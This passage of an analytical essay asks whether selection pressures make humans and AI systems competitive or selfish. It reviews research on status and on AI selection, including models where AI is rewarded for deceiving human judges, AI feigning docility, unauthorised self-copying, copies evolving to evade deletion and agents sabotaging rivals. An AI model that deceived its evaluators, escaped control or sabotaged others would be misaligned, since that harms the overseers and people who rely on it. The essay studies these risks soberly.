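In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled how much energy people would put into growing a brain, depending on the kinds of problem it helped them solve. The model best matched real human brains and bodies when 60% of the problems were ecological, such as finding food, 30% called for cooperation and 10% involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant. The result depends on the model's assumptions about what a larger brain is good for, but it is hard to reconcile with the simple view that people became clever by outwitting their neighbours.

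Ngo's argument could still hold, because it is about motives as well as intelligence. Even if people evolved large brains for finding food, they may also have evolved a desire for rank.

### How much do people want to outrank others?

The psychologists Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the evidence in 2015 and concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive. They defined status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference. People can earn these by being useful to others, so someone can want status without wanting others to fail.

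Selection may have favoured this desire. In 2016 Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined results from 33 nonindustrial societies and found a correlation of 0.19 between men's status and their reproductive success. Status therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in reproductive success, but selection can act on small differences over many generations. Men's reproduction is also partly zero-sum, because a man with several wives leaves other men with none. Selection for rank should therefore be stronger where a few men father most of the children than where nearly every man has one partner.

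Surveys have asked people to choose directly between income and rank. In 1998 the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway offered 257 staff and students at Harvard's school of public health a choice between two imaginary worlds with the same prices:

| | Your income | Other people's income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World A | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| World B | $100,000 | $200,000 |

About half chose world A, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead. If a person values their own income minus *k* times everyone else's, they prefer world A when

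50 − 25*k* > 100 − 200*k*

which means that *k* is above about 0.29. But far fewer people made the same kind of choice about holidays, where they preferred more time off even if others got more still. Concern for rank therefore depends on what is being ranked.

These answers also don't show that people value rank for its own sake. Someone might want a higher income than the neighbours to get the best house on the street or attract a partner, even after hearing that prices are the same in both worlds. And because the money was imaginary, people lost nothing by giving it up.

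Choices with real money suggest that the wish to get ahead is weaker. Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) had students in Zurich divide money between themselves and others many times. The students fell into three groups. Two of the groups, which included roughly 90% of the students, were willing to give up some money to help others. Students in the third would pay to reduce another person's earnings when they were behind, but were selfish when they were ahead. None of the groups paid to extend a lead. Students sharing small sums with strangers may not tell us much about politics or courtship, but the results suggest that people often dislike falling behind without valuing other people's losses in general.

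### Generosity, gossip and the punishment of bullies

Social selection can also favour cooperation. If people can choose their partners, anyone who cheats or bullies may end up with none. In a 2007 experiment by Pat Barclay and Robb Willer, people gave more to a partner when an observer would use their behaviour to choose whom to play with next. They gave less when the observer could see what they did but had no choice of partner. Psychologists call this *competitive altruism*, because people compete to be chosen by being more generous than others. The selection rule is competitive, but the behaviour it favours is helpful. (The generosity could in principle become wasteful display, as in runaway social selection.)

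Groups can also act against those who try to dominate them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described how members of many foraging bands mock, shun and occasionally kill men who try to take control. Another anthropologist, Richard Wrangham, argues that such killings gradually removed the most aggressive men and in effect domesticated our species.

Punishing bullies may not remove the desire for power. A man who wants to dominate but hides it until he has allies may escape the punishment that an open bully receives. This kind of selection would favour both gentler people and more careful schemers. Developers who train AI systems by penalising aggressive behaviour face a similar problem.

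A commenter on *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* pointed out that honesty also evolved through interactions between people. Another replied that it evolved because groups could make liars worse off, and that this pressure would be missing if a single AI learned among people who didn't adapt to it. Both points seem right. We can learn something from human history about AI trained among rivals only if we know how those rivals can respond. Agents that can leave a bad partner or unite against a bully may learn very different habits from agents that must play whoever comes next.

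### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

AI systems might evolve even if nobody trained them together. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would act on AI through competition between companies and countries. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ, some must leave more copies than others, and copies must resemble their originals. AI systems appear to meet all three conditions.

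Hendrycks then argues that firms and governments will hand over more and more decisions to the most effective AI agents. He expects these agents to tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints, because firms that use them will outcompete firms that don't. Animals mostly help relatives or others that are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity will protect people once AI is more capable than they are.

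However, a system that is selfish in this sense need not want to beat others. It could seek its own survival and take resources without caring how its rivals did. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) suggests that competitive training could favour traits such as aggression and spite, for example when developers select agents by relative performance. As with the two firms that overproduce, such selection rewards harming others only if agents can affect each other's scores.

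### Breeding dogs and breeding AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that pet dogs do too. Dogs vary, some have more puppies than others, and puppies resemble their parents. Yet many breeds have become gentle and obedient, because people don't let aggressive dogs breed. Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. An animal is domesticated if people decide which individuals reproduce, and it *goes feral* if it regains control of its own breeding. By this standard, current AI is domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop and release.

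They also argue that market competition doesn't necessarily make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem unsafe and governments set strict rules. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades.

The comparison with airlines is less helpful when an AI system's harm falls on someone other than its buyer. Passengers want a safe aircraft because they will be on it. A company that buys an AI sales agent may be happy for it to spread rumours about a competitor, as long as the company doesn't get caught. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeders can select for aggression, as they have with some fighting dogs, and that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe. If customers keep choosing the agents that harm rivals most, human control over reproduction won't prevent competitive behaviour.

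An AI system might also pretend to be docile because it knows that people are selecting for docility. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be somewhat selfish to have a reason to pretend, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair objection to an argument based only on market selection, but on Ngo's argument, earlier training might already have given the system such a motive.

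### Selection for deception under human control

Deception can also spread without any prior selfishness, even when people control which systems get copied. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors (*recursive self-improvement*). People can't control what each system designs, but they set its fitness, which is the amount of computing power its descendants get.

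A system's long-term success depends on its descendants' fitness as well as its own. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 but its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. After one generation, the first line is twice as large as the second. After nine generations, the first line is still at 2 units, while the second has grown to 1.1⁸, or about 2.14, and will keep growing.

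Fitness may not rise over time in this model, because a good program can design worse successors. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have a fixed minimum chance, above zero, of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes more copies of itself. The locked copies preserve good programs even if their other descendants get worse.

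Harris then supposes that human judges award fitness partly for usefulness and partly for deception that makes a system look useful. If a system can gain up to 8 points from usefulness and up to 2 from deception, and can do both at once, selection leads towards a score of 10. The systems become as useful as possible, but also as deceptive as the judges reward them for being. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Systems might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human judges.

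This is a model of breeding, and it makes human control over reproduction less reassuring, because breeders get the traits they reward, which may not be the traits they want. The same reasoning suggests that sabotage would spread if it earned a system more computing power, but Harris doesn't model this, because the lines of descent don't interact. The model also doesn't show what a deceptive system wants.

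### Machines that make more of themselves

Economists have asked whether market prices could restrain selfish machines. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an economy where machines produce both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine's software determines how many new machines it builds before it switches to consumer goods, and every new machine gets a copy of that software. People can't change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

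In the best outcome for people, each machine makes one replacement and spends the rest of its output on consumer goods. But a copying error could produce a machine that makes slightly more than one copy. If buyers can see exactly what its software does, they can refuse to pay for its copies, so its owner has no reason to give it enough electricity to spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty one gets as much electricity as the others and its descendants take over.

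Ely and Szentes are most interested in the case in between, where buyers see the number of copies a machine has made, but with some error. Suppose the error is never more than 0.1 in either direction, and larger errors are steadily rarer. A normal machine makes one copy, so its reading never exceeds 1.1, and buyers could scrap the copies of any machine with a higher reading.

| Copies each machine makes | Chance that buyers detect it | Change in its numbers per generation |
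| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.02 | 2% | about 0 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8% |

Buyers eliminate machines that make many extra copies, but those that make only 1% more go undetected and double in number about every 140 generations. Ely and Szentes prove that some small error in the software can always spread if the readings are even slightly imperfect. The only stable outcome is an economy where machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume.

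The result is less alarming given how slowly the machines would spread. If the readings were ten times as accurate, the fastest-spreading machines would grow by only about 0.005% per generation and take nearly 14,000 generations to double. People would have plenty of time to notice if a generation lasted a year, but much less if it lasted an hour.

The proof also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of detecting a machine that makes 1.01 copies, and the number of such machines would fall. And people in the model can't inspect machines in other ways, correct their software or ban them.

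The self-promoting machines displace the others only by making more copies, without attacking them or trying to outrank them. The model therefore shows how selection could harm people through a market, but it gives no reason to expect machines to want to beat one another.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, distinguishes two scenarios in which AI could evolve. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises in an open environment that no one controls.

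Tierra, an early digital ecosystem, is a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and arms races, though only inside a closed simulation.

Müller and colleagues accept that AI breeding is now mostly under human control, but doubt it will stay that way. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't help the animals escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of their paper, developers will instead select AI for intelligence, which could make it better at deceiving people and escaping control.

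Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that a system can become more skilled without becoming more ambitious, but chess programs don't understand their own situation, so they are weak evidence about systems that can plan and act in the world.

The two sides also disagree about whether humans are already losing control. Anyone can copy and alter an AI system whose weights are public, and users may select for traits that the original developers tried to remove. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it with the history of dogs and crops, which many people bred for different purposes without a central plan. With many breeders who want different things, AI systems might even be less likely to all evolve in the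 same direction.

Boudry is right that selection by many people isn't blind, but their aims matter as much as their number. If most users wanted agents that could outbid, outsell or outmanoeuvre other people's agents, their separate choices could all favour competitiveness.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) adds that developers have to judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour, so tests can miss rare but disastrous failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, but it will fail about 100 times if people use it for a million tasks. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Such copying isn't evolution yet, but it could allow an ecosystem to begin.

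### What would happen if AI went feral?

Both sides agree that AI systems that copied themselves freely would be dangerous. They would compete with people for computing power and money, and attempts to remove them could select for copies that are harder to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has a trait that helps it avoid deletion. If each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, evasive copies make up about 5% of the survivors after one round and 71% after two.

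Boudry expects an arms race with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, and thinks well-behaved AI could help with the defence. Müller and colleagues think the possible harm is so great that governments should act before the danger is certain. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators first need measurable ways to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

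Even in the wild, selection wouldn't necessarily favour a desire to beat other AI systems. A program that avoided deletion and found unused computers could spread without meeting a rival. Harming other programs would help it only if that freed resources it could use, or if its selection depended on how well it did relative to the programs it harmed. If programs needed one another's help to find computers or repair their code, those that attacked their partners might lose more than they gained.

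The same questions apply to AI agents that people still control. If companies keep the agents that earn the most money, an agent can succeed by serving customers well, or by making deals with other companies' agents or sabotaging them. Good security and strict laws would make sabotage less profitable, and cooperation would be more profitable if agents could refuse to deal with known cheats. But an agent that sabotaged a competitor might only be doing what its owner wanted, without wanting to win itself.
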